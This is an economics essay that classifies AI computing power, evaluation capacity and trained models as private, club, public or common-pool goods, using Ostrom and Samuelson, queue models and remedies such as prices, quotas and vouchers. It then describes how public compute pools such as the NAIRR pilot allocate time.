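# Are shared AI computing power and evaluation capacity public goods or common-pool resources?

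## What makes something a public good or a common-pool resource?

In economics, a public good is something that many people can use without using it up, and that it is hard to stop anyone from using. A common-pool resource is just as hard to keep people from using, but each person's use leaves less for others. Economists developed the two ideas for cases such as national defence and fisheries. Some writers now apply them to artificial intelligence, where developers, governments and researchers share computing power, test results and the people who run the tests. The label matters in practice because people who call something a public good usually ask for funding, while people who call it a common-pool resource usually ask for limits on its use.

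Suppose three companies are about to release AI models, and all want the same outside team to test their models in March. The team is a third-party evaluator, a public or private organisation that tests models it did not build. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and the team has enough staff for one a month. It also needs compute, the processing power used to train, run or test a model, which engineers measure in chip-hours or operations. Most of the compute behind a model goes into training runs, the computations that produce a model or train it further. If the team tests one company's model in March, the other two companies have to wait. The team publishes its report in April. All three companies read it, as does anyone else who wants to, and one person's reading doesn't reduce what is available to others.

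Economists call a good rival when one person's use leaves less for others, so the team's time is rival and the report is not. A good is excludable when someone can, at reasonable cost, keep people from using it. Together, these two tests give four kinds of good, listed here with an everyday example and an AI example of each.

| | Keeping people out is cheap | Keeping people out is costly |
|---|---|---|
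| **Rival** | **Private good.** A sandwich; an hour on a rented AI chip | **Common-pool resource.** A fishing ground; the atmosphere's room for emissions from the power plants that supply training runs |
| **Not rival** | **Club good.** A half-empty cinema; an evaluation report that only subscribers can read | **Public good.** Street lighting; an evaluation report on the open web |

The two reports in the bottom row could have identical text. The testing team's time in March belongs in the top row, but which cell depends on how hard it would be for the team to turn a company away.

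Both tests are matters of degree. A cinema is a club good until it fills up, after which one more customer takes a seat from someone else. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (Rayamajhee and Paniagua, 2020) gives an example from irrigation in Nepal. Farmers in the mountains draw on a river that melting snow keeps refilling, so one farmer's use barely reduces the water left for others. On the Terai plains, a canal brings a limited amount from a reservoir, so any water one farmer takes is unavailable to the others. Irrigation water is therefore much more rival on the plains than in the mountains.

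### Where the four categories came from

The idea that some goods serve everybody at once is older than its vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry takes it back to John Stuart Mill, the Italian writer Ugo Mazzola and the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. The modern definition dates from 1954, when the American economist Paul Samuelson published a three-page paper on what he called collective consumption goods. For a private good, the total quantity X is the sum of what each person consumes:

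X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

For a collective consumption good the same units serve everyone, so each person consumes the whole:

X = xᵢ for every person i

Samuelson wrote that one person's consumption of a public good "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good". From this he derived the condition for supplying public goods efficiently.

Samuelson's definition has no separate test for whether people can be excluded from a good. That test came from the economist Richard Musgrave. In *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Desmarais-Tremblay traces it to a long footnote from 1939, in which Musgrave attacked the theory that taxes are voluntary payments for services. Musgrave reasoned that if very many people share the cost of a service, any one of them can pay less without visibly reducing the supply. Because the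 others don't notice, they don't retaliate, and the person who underpaid is better off. But if everyone does this, the service shrinks. Two years later he added that people hold back because they know nobody can exclude them from the benefits. Economists now call this free-riding, which means benefiting from a good without helping to pay for it.

In the 1930s an Italian authority on public finance still described free riders as a "pathological" group. Musgrave assumed universal selfishness only for the sake of argument, and his dissertation had called the purely egoistic motive as unrealistic as the purely altruistic one. Later writers kept the assumption but dropped the caveat, and by the time the economist Mancur Olson extended the argument to all collective action in 1965, free-riding had become the normal expectation.

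Musgrave took a long time to separate the two tests. In 1957 he was still inferring one from the other, arguing that if everyone consumes the same amount, nobody can be excluded. As Desmarais-Tremblay points out, this is close to a tautology, since an excluded person would not be consuming the same amount. Musgrave published the definition with two independent criteria in 1969, and the two-by-two table in a 1973 textbook written with his wife, Peggy Musgrave. Most textbooks cite only Samuelson, and Elinor Ostrom also credited Samuelson with both tests.

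The tests should be kept separate because they identify different market problems. Charging for a non-rival good is wasteful because the price turns away people who could have used it at no extra cost. When a good is non-excludable, the seller cannot make users pay. A subscribers-only evaluation report has only the first problem.

That combination is the club good, which the American economist James Buchanan introduced in 1965. What a member gets out of a swimming pool depends on how many others share it, so a club has a best size, at which the saving from splitting the bill with one more person just balances the extra crowding. A retrospective in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, *James Buchanan*, presents clubs as a reply to Samuelson, whose analysis relied on a social welfare function, a single ranking of outcomes for society as a whole. Buchanan wanted an arrangement in which each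 person pays exactly what they are willing to pay and no outside observer has to judge what they gain. Rayamajhee and Paniagua note a weakness in the theory, which is that it assumes a cheap means of exclusion. Buchanan also had doubts about the pure public good, and called its definition "highly restrictive" in a 1968 chapter, available as Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*.

The common-pool category came from separate work on overuse. In the same year as Samuelson's paper, the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon explained why a fishery that nobody controls attracts boats until they compete away its entire surplus. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the argument its best-known form in 1968, using the example of a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the full benefit but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so every herder keeps adding animals. Garrido-Merchán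 (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, states the policy conclusion that came with this argument, that only private ownership or outside coercion can prevent collapse.

Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, political scientists at Indiana University, added this kind of resource to the table in 1977 and named it a common-pool resource. Elinor Ostrom had spent part of the 1960s studying a groundwater basin on the Californian coast, where so many public and private producers were pumping that seawater had begun to seep in. Each gallon one producer pumped was unavailable to the others, yet no producer could easily stop the others from pumping. The Ostroms also preferred "subtractable" to "rival", treated both tests as matters of degree, and renamed club goods "toll goods", because small public bodies provide many of them too.

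### Open access, common property and ownership

Elinor Ostrom's later work showed that a shared resource can have rules, correcting the assumption, encouraged by Hardin's essay, that it has none. Hardin's pasture is open access, meaning that nobody may be refused and no rule limits how much anyone takes. Most shared pastures and fisheries are not open access. The political scientist Edella Schlager compared 44 groups of inshore fishers, none of them under government management. She found that 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much restraint they had to show, while the other 11 had no organisation. The groups with rules are examples of common property, in which a group with a known membership holds the resource and sets terms for using it.

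The count is enough to refute the claim that users of a common pool cannot organise. It does not show that they usually succeed, because it comes from case studies that other researchers had chosen to write, and a group can have rules and still deplete its fishery. Ostrom condensed the common features of the durable arrangements into eight design principles, but these concern self-government rather than kinds of goods.

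The other habit was to infer who should own a resource from the kind of resource it was. Economists had long written of "common property resources", a phrase that confuses a resource's characteristics with its ownership. A common-pool resource may belong to a government, a company, a community or nobody. In 1992, Schlager and Ostrom divided ownership into five rights: to enter the resource, withdraw units from it, manage it, decide who else may use it, and sell or lease any of these rights. Different people can hold different rights. A researcher who wins a month on a university's computing cluster may enter it and withdraw chip-hours, but she cannot admit a colleague or sell a week she does not need. The university holds the remaining rights, or only some of them if a government paid for the machines and attached conditions.

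So classifying an AI resource as a common pool does not settle whether the state should run it. Rayamajhee and Paniagua worry that the four-cell table can mislead analysts about this. Analysts once moved straight from "public good" to "government must provide it", and they can just as easily assume that each of the four cells requires a particular institution. The cell identifies the difficulty an owner will face, but several kinds of owner may be able to cope with it.

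### Too little produced, too much taken

Shared resources can have a provision problem, in which people contribute too little to creating or maintaining them, and an appropriation problem, in which people take too much of what already exists. Public goods have only the provision problem, since nobody can take too much of, say, a published report. Common-pool resources usually have both. For example, somebody must dig an irrigation canal and clear the silt each spring, and the farmers must then divide the water.

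The appropriation problem is easy to produce in the laboratory. Elinor Ostrom and the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker gave groups of eight people tokens to divide between a market with a fixed return and a shared market whose return depended on everyone's investment. Standard game theory predicted that self-interested players would each put eight tokens in the shared market, for a total of 64, although the group would do far better if it put in only 36. In the version where players could not talk to each other, they put in even more than 64.

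Behaviour over time also differs between the two kinds of experiment. Rayamajhee and Paniagua report from Ostrom's work that contributions in public goods experiments fall in pulses over the rounds. In common-pool experiments, cooperation rises in later rounds once players can punish those who take too much. This is a reason to doubt that one remedy will work for both, though laboratory players, with small stakes and anonymous partners, are very different from companies with lawyers.

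For the testing team, provision means recruiting, training and paying the testers, and securing the compute they need. Appropriation means deciding which company gets the team in March. More money would ease both problems in the long run, because a second team could serve a second company, but it wouldn't help this March, since testers take time to train. For the published report, the only question is who pays for it. The free-rider argument applies in full there, because each of the three companies would like the other two to pay.

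### When the harm is only a higher price

A resource can become expensive without being a strained commons, though people often confuse the two. Economists separate them by distinguishing two kinds of externality, meaning a harm or benefit to someone who did not agree to it. A pecuniary externality works only through prices, while a true externality changes what people can physically produce or enjoy.

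Suppose a large developer's order raises the price of an AI chip from $30,000 to $33,000. A university that had planned to buy 100 chips would now pay $300,000 more for them. It is worse off and did not agree to the change, but the chip seller receives the extra money. If the university buys only 90 chips, the other ten go to a buyer willing to pay the higher price. In a competitive market, such price rises direct scarce goods to the buyers who value them most in money terms. A rule that blocked the rise would lengthen the queue without adding any chips. By contrast, when a data centre's diesel generators pollute the air in a nearby town, the residents are worse off and no seller gains what they lose.

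Only a true externality shows that users are overdrawing a shared resource. Complaints that big laboratories have priced universities out of compute may be fair as complaints about distribution, and a government may well subsidise academic buyers because of them, but they do not make the chip market a common pool. This argument assumes a competitive market. If a buyer hoards chips to keep them from its rivals, or if one seller can restrict supply, a price change can accompany a real loss of output. The problem is then market power, which calls for competition law more than for a cap on use.

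### Can knowledge be a commons?

Knowledge seems to fit Samuelson's definition of a public good, since any number of people can read the same findings. In 2007 Charlotte Hess, an information specialist, and Elinor Ostrom nonetheless proposed studying it as a commons. As Garrido-Merchán reports their reasoning, they distinguished the content from what keeps it usable. Copying a dataset takes nothing away from it, but hosting it, documenting it, correcting its errors and tracking its origins take labour and equipment. An hour that a curator spends on one dataset is not available for another.

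An AI benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule used to compare models, involves both non-rival and rival resources. The items are non-rival because a thousand laboratories can download them without limiting each other's use. If some items turn out to have wrong answers, finding and repairing them takes maintainers' time, which is rival, and each laboratory may wait for another to volunteer.

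Garrido-Merchán extends the term "commons" much further. He divides AI into five layers (data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and argues that each is a commons because each is subtractable in some respect that matters for governance. This test is very easy to meet. A street lamp needs an electrician, whose time is rival, but its light is still a public good. If needing upkeep were enough to make a good a commons, there would be almost no public goods. His own diagram of AI governance suggests that he calls a resource a commons when a group holds the decision rights collectively, however rival the resource is. In this usage, "commons" describes a way of governing. It may be a very good way to govern a dataset, but by the Ostroms' own correction, we can't use it to determine what kind of good the dataset is.

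Hess and Ostrom's work suggests classifying each part of a bundle of resources separately. A dataset, the server that hosts it and the people who maintain it can fall into three different categories of goods.

### Is "public" a fact or a policy?

A more radical objection is to the table itself. Whether anyone can exclude users depends on the law and technology of the day, so perhaps "public good" only describes a policy that someone adopted. The P2P Foundation's *Advancing the Concept of Public Goods* argues that goods often become private or public because of deliberate policy choices, and are in most cases social constructs. Rayamajhee and Paniagua make the same argument in *Elinor Ostrom and the Contestable Nature of Goods*, a column for the Chilean think tank Fundación para el Progreso. Irrigation water, for example, may seem non-excludable until farmers adopt rules that make it excludable.

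The lighthouse is a well-known example supporting this objection. Samuelson used it as his model of a public good because its beam helps every ship in sight and the keeper cannot charge them. In 1974 the British economist Ronald Coase studied the history of lighthouses in England and Wales and found that private parties were involved in supplying them. The economists Rosolino Candela and Vincent Geloso later described how private supply could work for lightships. A ship at sea can use the light for free, but it eventually needs a port, and whoever sells access to the port can add a charge for the light. Tying a good that is hard to charge for to one that is easy to charge for creates a means of exclusion. An evaluator could do much the same by giving its findings only to companies that also buy its testing.

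The economist Tyler Cowen had generalised the argument in 1985. He held that nearly any good can be made to look more public or more private by changing the technology, the method of distribution or the quantity under discussion. Rayamajhee and Paniagua illustrate his case with films. Broadcast television was open to anyone with a set. They say the Betamax cassette then made films subtractable, since a cassette in one household is unavailable to another, and streaming later reversed this. But only the cassette was rival. The film on it remained non-rival, which is why copying was such a problem for the studios. The argument is strong against the exclusion test but much weaker against the rivalry test. No law could give three companies the same tester's undivided attention at the same time. Nor does charging ships for a lighthouse make its light rival. A captain who will not pay may have to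 sail without the light, but excluding him saves nobody any money.

Even exclusion depends only partly on law and technology. Rayamajhee and Paniagua use the Maine lobster fishery to show how changeable a good can be, but it shows the limits of that change at least as well. Before about 1920, Maine lobstermen guarded their grounds by destroying intruders' gear. The large wooden traps sat on the sea floor with a buoy above each, so a stranger's traps were easy to spot and cut loose. Motorboats then let everyone fish further out and for longer. In the south of the state, where the coast is a tangle of deep bays, watching for intruders became almost impossible and the old system failed. In the north, where the coastline is straighter, the lobstermen kept outsiders away with small changes to their routine. Both areas were in the same state and had the same new technology, but the shape of the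 coast, which nobody had chosen, made it harder to keep people out in the south.

Excludability therefore depends on how hard it would be to keep users out if the law permitted it, including the work of monitoring and enforcement. For AI, this varies widely. An evaluation report is easy to withhold while it sits on the evaluator's own machines and nearly impossible to withdraw once people have copied it, so its classification can change within hours. Keeping one more power plant from emitting into the atmosphere takes inspectors and usually an agreement between governments that do not trust each other. The testing team can refuse a company with an email. If a new law required the team to accept every company that applied, its schedule would soon be as crowded as Hardin's pasture, but the law would be the cause, and a legislature could end the crowding by allowing the team to refuse companies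 again.

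## Is a shared pool of AI computing power a public good or a common-pool resource?

A computing cluster is a group of chips wired together so that they can work on a single job. Its users compete for chip-hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour. Chip-hours are rival because a chip that spends an hour on one group's training run can't spend the same hour on another's. They are also excludable because the cluster's operator can keep a user out by canceling their login. A chip-hour is therefore a private good.

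Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also conclude that compute is highly excludable and rivalrous, which they call "key attributes of a private good". Whoever holds the chips decides who can use them and can disconnect them from the network if necessary. Hackers can steal computing time, but the operator can shut them out after noticing the intrusion. The paper looks for ways governments could influence AI development, so it compares compute with data and algorithms. It rates compute high on excludability, data medium and algorithms low. Algorithms rate low because anyone can easily copy a published paper, even after the original website has taken it down.

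The paper also calls compute detectable and quantifiable, which helps explain why exclusion is so easy. A cluster's software can record every chip-hour by user, so the operator can bill, cap or suspend anyone, whereas no producer in the Californian groundwater basin that Elinor Ostrom studied could easily stop the others from pumping. A government can usually spot a large data centre from outside, since 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts by Sastry and colleagues' estimate, but it needs the owner's cooperation to learn what is running inside. The classification is therefore more reliable for an operator dealing with its own users than for a state trying to control somebody else's machines.

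Members of a pool share the right to submit jobs to the cluster, which is slightly different from sharing chip-hours. When the cluster is quiet, one more user slows nobody down and uses chip-hours that would otherwise go to waste, since they can't be stored. Access to the pool is therefore a club good rather than a public good or a common-pool resource, at least until the pool gets crowded.

### How a cluster gets crowded

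Suppose a cluster runs one job at a time and can finish 10 jobs a day on average. Jobs arrive at random moments and vary in length. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from submitting a job to getting the result, in days, is

time = 1 / (10 − jobs arriving per day)

| Jobs arriving per day | Average time per job | Jobs waiting or running at an average moment |
|---|---|---|
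| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |

The last column is the first multiplied by the second, which gives the total job-days that users spend waiting or running each day. When arrivals rise from eight to nine, that total rises from four to nine. The ninth job accounts for one of the five extra job-days. The other four come from the first eight jobs, each of which now takes half a day longer. The ninth user notices only her own day, but four-fifths of the delay she causes falls on other people. This is a true externality, because the others lose time and nobody gains it.

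Real clusters run many jobs side by side and some users can plan ahead, so the numbers will differ. But in most queues with irregular arrivals, waits grow slowly at first and then very quickly as the machine approaches full use. In this example, users wait twice as long when the cluster is busy 95% of the time as when it is busy 90% of the time. An operator judged on how little of the hardware sits idle may therefore be running a pool that works badly for its members.

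### A price, a quota or a priority rule

To compare the remedies, suppose a day's delay costs every user $100. Eight of the nine daily jobs are worth $1,000 each and the ninth is worth $300. If access is free, the ninth user submits her job because it is worth more than the $100 that a day's wait costs her. The nine jobs are then worth $7,400 a day after subtracting the cost of waiting. Without the ninth job, the total would be $7,600.

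A fee of $400 per job, equal to the cost of the delay that the ninth job imposes on the others, would solve this. The ninth user would face $500 in fees and waiting for a job worth $300, so she would stay away, while the other eight would still pay. The pool would collect $3,200 a day, and the group would still benefit from that money because the operator could spend it on more chips or return it to the members.

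A quota of eight jobs a day gives the same short wait, but the operator has to know which job to refuse. If it picks one of the nine at random, it will usually turn away a $1,000 job, and the average value falls to about $6,980 a day, which is worse than having no limit. The quota does better if a committee can tell the valuable jobs from the others, though reviewing the jobs also takes the committee time.

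Under a priority rule, the operator admits everyone but runs the ninth job only when no other job needs the machine, interrupting it whenever one arrives. The first eight jobs then take half a day each, as they would without the ninth. The ninth takes five days on average: the one day it took before, plus the four days of delay it used to impose on the others. Its owner now bears all the delay her decision causes, and at $100 a day she would probably withdraw. This rule could suit a public pool that isn't allowed to charge, but everyone will claim their job is urgent if they can do so for free.

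The operator could also buy more hardware. If the cluster finished 11 jobs a day, the wait for nine users would fall back to half a day, a large gain from 10% more capacity. But this only works if the shorter wait does not attract more users.

### When a pool behaves like a common-pool resource

If access is free and there is no shortage of people with a $300 job, they will keep submitting until the wait costs as much as the job is worth, which happens at three days. If the operator then doubles the capacity to 20 jobs a day, more people submit until the wait is three days again. The cluster finishes about twice as many jobs, but no user is better off than if she had never applied, because waiting has used up all the value. The same thing happens to boats in H. Scott Gordon's uncontrolled fishery.

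A shared pool of computing power becomes a common-pool resource only if use is free, eligibility is so broad that demand exceeds capacity, and refusing people is politically difficult. Blocking someone's login is still technically easy. But an agency that has promised computing time to every researcher in the country will face complaints from universities and legislators whenever it refuses someone, which makes exclusion difficult in practice.

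Existing pools meet these conditions to different degrees. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, describe three of them:

- EuroHPC, the European Union's network of supercomputers, is free and open to academics, public bodies and companies that commit to publishing their results. Users have to apply, however, so the operator can still refuse.
- The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States had capacity equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100 chips by their calculation, which they think is too little for the country's researchers.
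- The China Computing Net is meant to work like a water or electricity utility, with researchers paying for what they use, so it lacks the first condition.

None of these pools is open access like Hardin's pasture. EuroHPC comes closest to a common-pool resource on price and eligibility, but how close depends on how freely its managers can refuse access.

A shared cluster also differs from a fishery in how it recovers from overuse. Overfishing this year can leave fewer fish next year, but a crowded cluster recovers as soon as people submit fewer jobs, and heavy use does not damage the chips. Overuse of a free pool therefore leads to long queues rather than collapse. The more lasting danger is to provision, because a free pool earns no revenue from users to replace its chips when they become obsolete.

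### Should the state supply compute because research is a public good?

Nagar and Eaves base their case for public supply of compute on the research it is used to produce, so their argument doesn't depend on compute itself being a public good. Scientific findings are non-rival and hard to keep from others, so a university that produces them captures little of their value and needs outside money to continue. A growing share of research needs AI chips, which universities can't afford in large numbers. If governments already pay for research because it is a public good, they should also pay for the compute it requires.

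The Public AI Network (2024), a group campaigning for AI under public control, wants essential AI tools to be available to everyone for free or at cost. It argues that public computing clusters and datasets could lower the barrier to entry for small firms by millions of dollars. In *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) judge how public an AI system is by whether people can access it, whether it serves public goals and whether the public has some control over it. They say public infrastructure need not be state-owned, as long as it is under public control. "Public" here describes a system's purpose and how it is governed, so chip-hours in a cluster that fully met all three criteria would still be rival.

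Much of this rests on a theory from the legal scholar Brett Frischmann, whose 2012 book *Infrastructure* defines infrastructure as "shared means for many ends", as quoted by Sieker and colleagues. A road carries commuters, freight and ambulances, and some of that traffic benefits people who never pay the driver. Those drivers are willing to pay less for the road than their use of it is worth to society. If the owner charges what the market will bear, they may be the first to drop out, and the loss will not appear in anyone's accounts. This argument about demand applies quite well to compute. The same chips can train a model of protein folding or a model that selects advertisements, and the advertiser can probably pay more even if the biology is worth more to society.

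Frischmann's theory also concerns resources that many people can use at once without much loss, like a road outside rush hour. A cluster with a queue is more like the road during rush hour. Sieker and colleagues infer from his work that managing infrastructure as a commons can enable broad, open access. But when the cluster is full, open access makes everyone wait, including the biologists the policy was meant to help. A full cluster is better suited to their own principle of "conditional computing", under which governments should attach conditions to scarce public compute so that it serves public goals such as openness.

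The input argument directly supports subsidising research, but a government that wants to own the machines needs a further reason. Laboratories also need test tubes, and few people conclude that the state should manufacture them. A cash grant would subsidise research while letting a university decide whether it needs chips or another statistician. A government might prefer ownership because it can buy more cheaply in bulk, or because it wants to protect researchers from dependence on a few cloud companies, as Sieker and colleagues do. Both reasons are reasonable, but they are claims about markets and don't depend on whether compute is a public good.

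The argument for supporting universities doesn't extend to start-ups that sell what they develop, because they can recover their costs from customers. Nagar and Eaves leave open whether public pools should serve such firms, and note that Europe's newer AI Factories, a set of supercomputing hubs, are designed partly for them. EuroHPC's condition that companies publish their results is a good answer, because publication makes at least part of what they produce a public good.

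### Can a group hold compute in common?

Garrido-Merchán accepts most of the classification above. He calls compute "the most clearly rival" of his five layers of AI and agrees that it is easy to measure and to deny to others. He concludes that compute normally ends up under private control and is the layer where a commons is hardest to sustain. He still thinks groups can and should hold some of it collectively, because otherwise the few organisations with large clusters decide what everyone else gets to build and test.

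Easy exclusion seems to me*less* of an obstacle than he suggests.

The same controls that let a company easily lock others out also let a group of universities easily enforce its own rules if they own the machines together. Ostrom's design principles include clear boundaries around the resource and its users, monitoring, and graduated penalties. A consortium can check its members' usage in a log, without the patrols lobstermen needed to find strangers' traps, and can punish a first offence by, for example, cutting the member's allowance by 10%.

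The harder problem is buying the cluster. Fishers inherit a fishing ground, but Sastry and colleagues put the cost of a large AI data centre at up to several billion dollars. Few groups of users can raise that much, so a government usually pays and tends to keep control over how the cluster is used. Garrido-Merchán calls NAIRR a "state-anchored quasi-commons" because administrators, rather than the researchers who use it, set eligibility and allocation.

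He also discusses federated learning, which avoids the need to buy a common cluster. In a group of hospitals, for example, each hospital trains a copy of a model on its own computers and its own patients' records. The hospitals then send only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which averages them into one shared model. Each hospital's chips remain its own private good, and the group shares only the model. This arrangement works well for sensitive data, but it doesn't help a hospital that has no computers.

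### Prices and vouchers

If compute is a private good, the usual way to ration it is to sell it. A price makes users weigh their own job against other people's, as the $400 fee did. Suppliers can also use prices to judge when adding capacity would be profitable, information that quotas and committees don't provide. Prices can vary by the hour, which encourages users who can wait to run their jobs at night and frees afternoon capacity for urgent work.

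Prices favour whoever has money, a problem that vouchers are meant to address. A government could give 1,000 research groups a $5,000 voucher each, to spend on compute from any seller, instead of building a $5 million cluster. The groups would choose the machines and the timing, and sellers would have to compete for their business. The cloud credits that companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate to NAIRR are a restricted form of voucher, because each credit can be spent only on the donor's own cloud.

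Vouchers have the advantage of separating the question of who deserves help from that of who runs the machines, but somebody still has to decide which 1,000 groups receive one. They also work less well when there are few sellers. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, that a few large providers dominated cloud computing, and that supply was difficult to increase quickly. In such a market, vouchers mostly raise the bids for the same chips, and part of the subsidy goes to the sellers. A government that buys chips for its own cluster has the same problem, because it is bidding in the same market.

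These three positions are easier to combine than their supporters imply. A government could pay for a cluster because research is a public good, let the universities that use it write the rules, and have them ration time with an internal currency of tokens. But the classification does rule out a pool that is free, open to everyone and never crowded.

### Why a chip shortage is not by itself a commons problem

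People sometimes treat the worldwide scarcity of AI chips as a tragedy of the commons on a larger scale. Supply is tight. Sastry and colleagues point out that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and these took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Every chip has an owner at every stage, and the owner can refuse to sell. Hardin's herders, by contrast, needed nobody's permission to use the pasture. Governments can block sales on a larger scale. Nagar and Eaves describe how American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips. If one buyer's order raises the price for the others, that is only a pecuniary externality. If a manufacturer keeps its price low and makes customers wait instead, the waiting is a real loss, but the manufacturer could end it by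 charging more.

Scarcity alone therefore doesn't make computing power a common-pool resource. Beachfront houses are scarce, and they aren't one. A shortage is a commons problem when buyers draw down something that no seller controls. That may be true of the atmosphere that absorbs emissions from the chips' power supply, but it isn't true of the chips. Shortages can also lead to hoarding, and Nagar and Eaves report that Chinese buyers wanted to hoard Nvidia's H20 chips. If a firm hoards chips to keep them from its rivals, the problem is market power.

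### Trained models are a different kind of good

A training run uses up chip-hours and produces a model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Copying the file takes nothing away from its owner. In *Beyond Private or Public*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) call large language models quasi-public goods because one model can serve many people at little extra cost, but its developer can restrict access. In the four-cell table, a model behind a paywall is a club good, and a model whose weights anyone can download is a public good.

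They measure this with a "Public Goods Index", the average of three scores between 0 and 1. The non-rivalry score is based on how much spare capacity a model has:

non-rivalry = q* / (q* + Q)

Here Q is the number of users and q* is the number at which the service becomes congested, so a model with q* users scores 0.5. The other two scores measure how open access is and whether the model's side effects on society are good or bad on balance. Meta's Llama scored highest of the five model families, at 0.767, followed by Alibaba's Qwen (0.633), Claude (0.537), Gemini (0.520) and ChatGPT (0.383). The index for OpenAI's models fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 for GPT-4 in 2023, as the company moved from open research to commercial services.

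The ranking matches the intuition that downloadable models are more public, but the index measures rivalry poorly. Llama and Qwen can both be downloaded, so their weights should be equally non-rival, yet Llama scores 1.00 on that dimension and Qwen 0.30. The gap probably comes from the proxies, which are request limits and counts of users or downloads. These mostly measure how busy the servers are. A chatbot slows down at peak times because its users are competing for chip-hours, so the congestion is in the compute, not the model. The third score also doesn't belong in a test of what type of good something is, because a private good can have very beneficial side effects, and averaging lets those offset restricted access.

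Charging for copies of a model's weights, considered separately from the servers that run them, turns away users who would have cost nothing to serve, though a developer may need the income to pay for training. Charging for chip-hours, by contrast, turns away users who would have delayed somebody else. The operator of a publicly funded pool therefore has a reason to ask users to publish the models they train, because scarce compute then produces something that everyone can use. Garrido-Merchán similarly argues that pooling compute does little to spread power if users of a shared cluster keep their models closed. The drawback is that publication is permanent, unlike access to the cluster, which an operator can cancel within a day. Once other people have copied a model's weights, its developer has no practical way to get them back, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

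## How do existing shared computing pools decide who gets time on them?

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom each run a public computing pool for AI research, and all three give chip-hours away. Because there is no price to discourage low-value jobs, the managers rely mostly on written applications. Researchers therefore have to put effort into applying, rather than wait as users of the free cluster described earlier did.

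### The American pool

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) since January 2024. Federal agencies pay for part of the hardware, mostly clusters at universities, and companies contribute the rest in kind. Antypas (2025) counted 26 industry and non-profit partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*. The cloud company Voltage Park said in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) that its contribution was one million hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

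Donors can also stop giving. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a guide for applicants, listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause". The federal machines in the guide include 1,360 H100-generation chips across five clusters, the largest of which has 608.

NAIRR controls only part of the time on its machines. Early in the pilot, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the machines held about 29,000 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. The comparison with 5,000 H100s comes from this estimate. But NAIRR projects could use the machines for only about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours (a node usually contains several GPUs). Running continuously for a year, 29,000 GPUs provide 254 million GPU-hours. If the allowance covered a year, NAIRR's share was about 1%, or about 10% if every hour was on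 an eight-GPU node. The 5,000 figure is therefore a much better measure of the machines' total size than of the computing time NAIRR could allocate.

Researchers and teachers must apply to the NAIRR Pilot through an eligible organisation in the United States, and companies are sometimes eligible. Projects must have an AI component, and the results must be made openly available. Dahan and colleagues describe a proposal of under three pages, which at least two reviewers assess in a roughly monthly round. A committee with a representative from every supplier then matches successful projects to machines and may grant less computing time than requested. Applicants hear within three months, or in about two weeks for a small trial on one machine. According to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, if a worthy project needs more than its chosen machine has available, the managers move it to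 another where possible.

A project must use its time within 12 months and report on its progress. The guide also tells researchers to apply only when they are ready to start immediately. These rules limit how long an award can sit idle, but a group that needs only half its hours gains nothing by returning the rest early.

By April 2025, NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, according to Antypas, who directed the NSF office responsible for computing infrastructure. At most 58% of requests had succeeded, though some may still have been under review. These figures count projects rather than computing hours, so the approval rate would understate the shortage if the committee approved projects but gave them only half the hours they requested.

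Antypas also reported that researchers were using 80% of the partners' resources, so some donated resources were idle while researchers elsewhere complained of scarcity. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) reproduced an earlier NSF survey in which one academic wrote, "We barely have enough to train the smallest models." Companies probably donate some resources that are not what applicants most need.

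The pilot had supported more than 800 projects by September 2026, with over 25 private partners. That month NSF announced a permanent operations centre. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will run the application portal, coordinate the suppliers and train users. A month earlier, NSF had announced a $100 million programme of regional hubs, where state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists will work together to expand access.

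NAIRR still had no permanent legal status in spring 2026, when a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would give it one. According to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*, the resource would offer computing power, curated datasets, training and "structured access to AI models". Legal status would make NAIRR harder to cancel, but it would not oblige companies to keep donating.

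Even with these additions, NSF does not expect to match the largest private clusters. Ellen Zegura, its acting head of computing research, said in January 2026 that there would be capacity "at the very highest end that NSF will be priced out of", according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. She wanted researchers to have broad access to the next level down, close enough to the top that a tested idea could move to a larger scale. This may be enough for most users, since interviewees in *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) said that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters. Being priced out is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to study how the largest models behave during training.

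### The European pool

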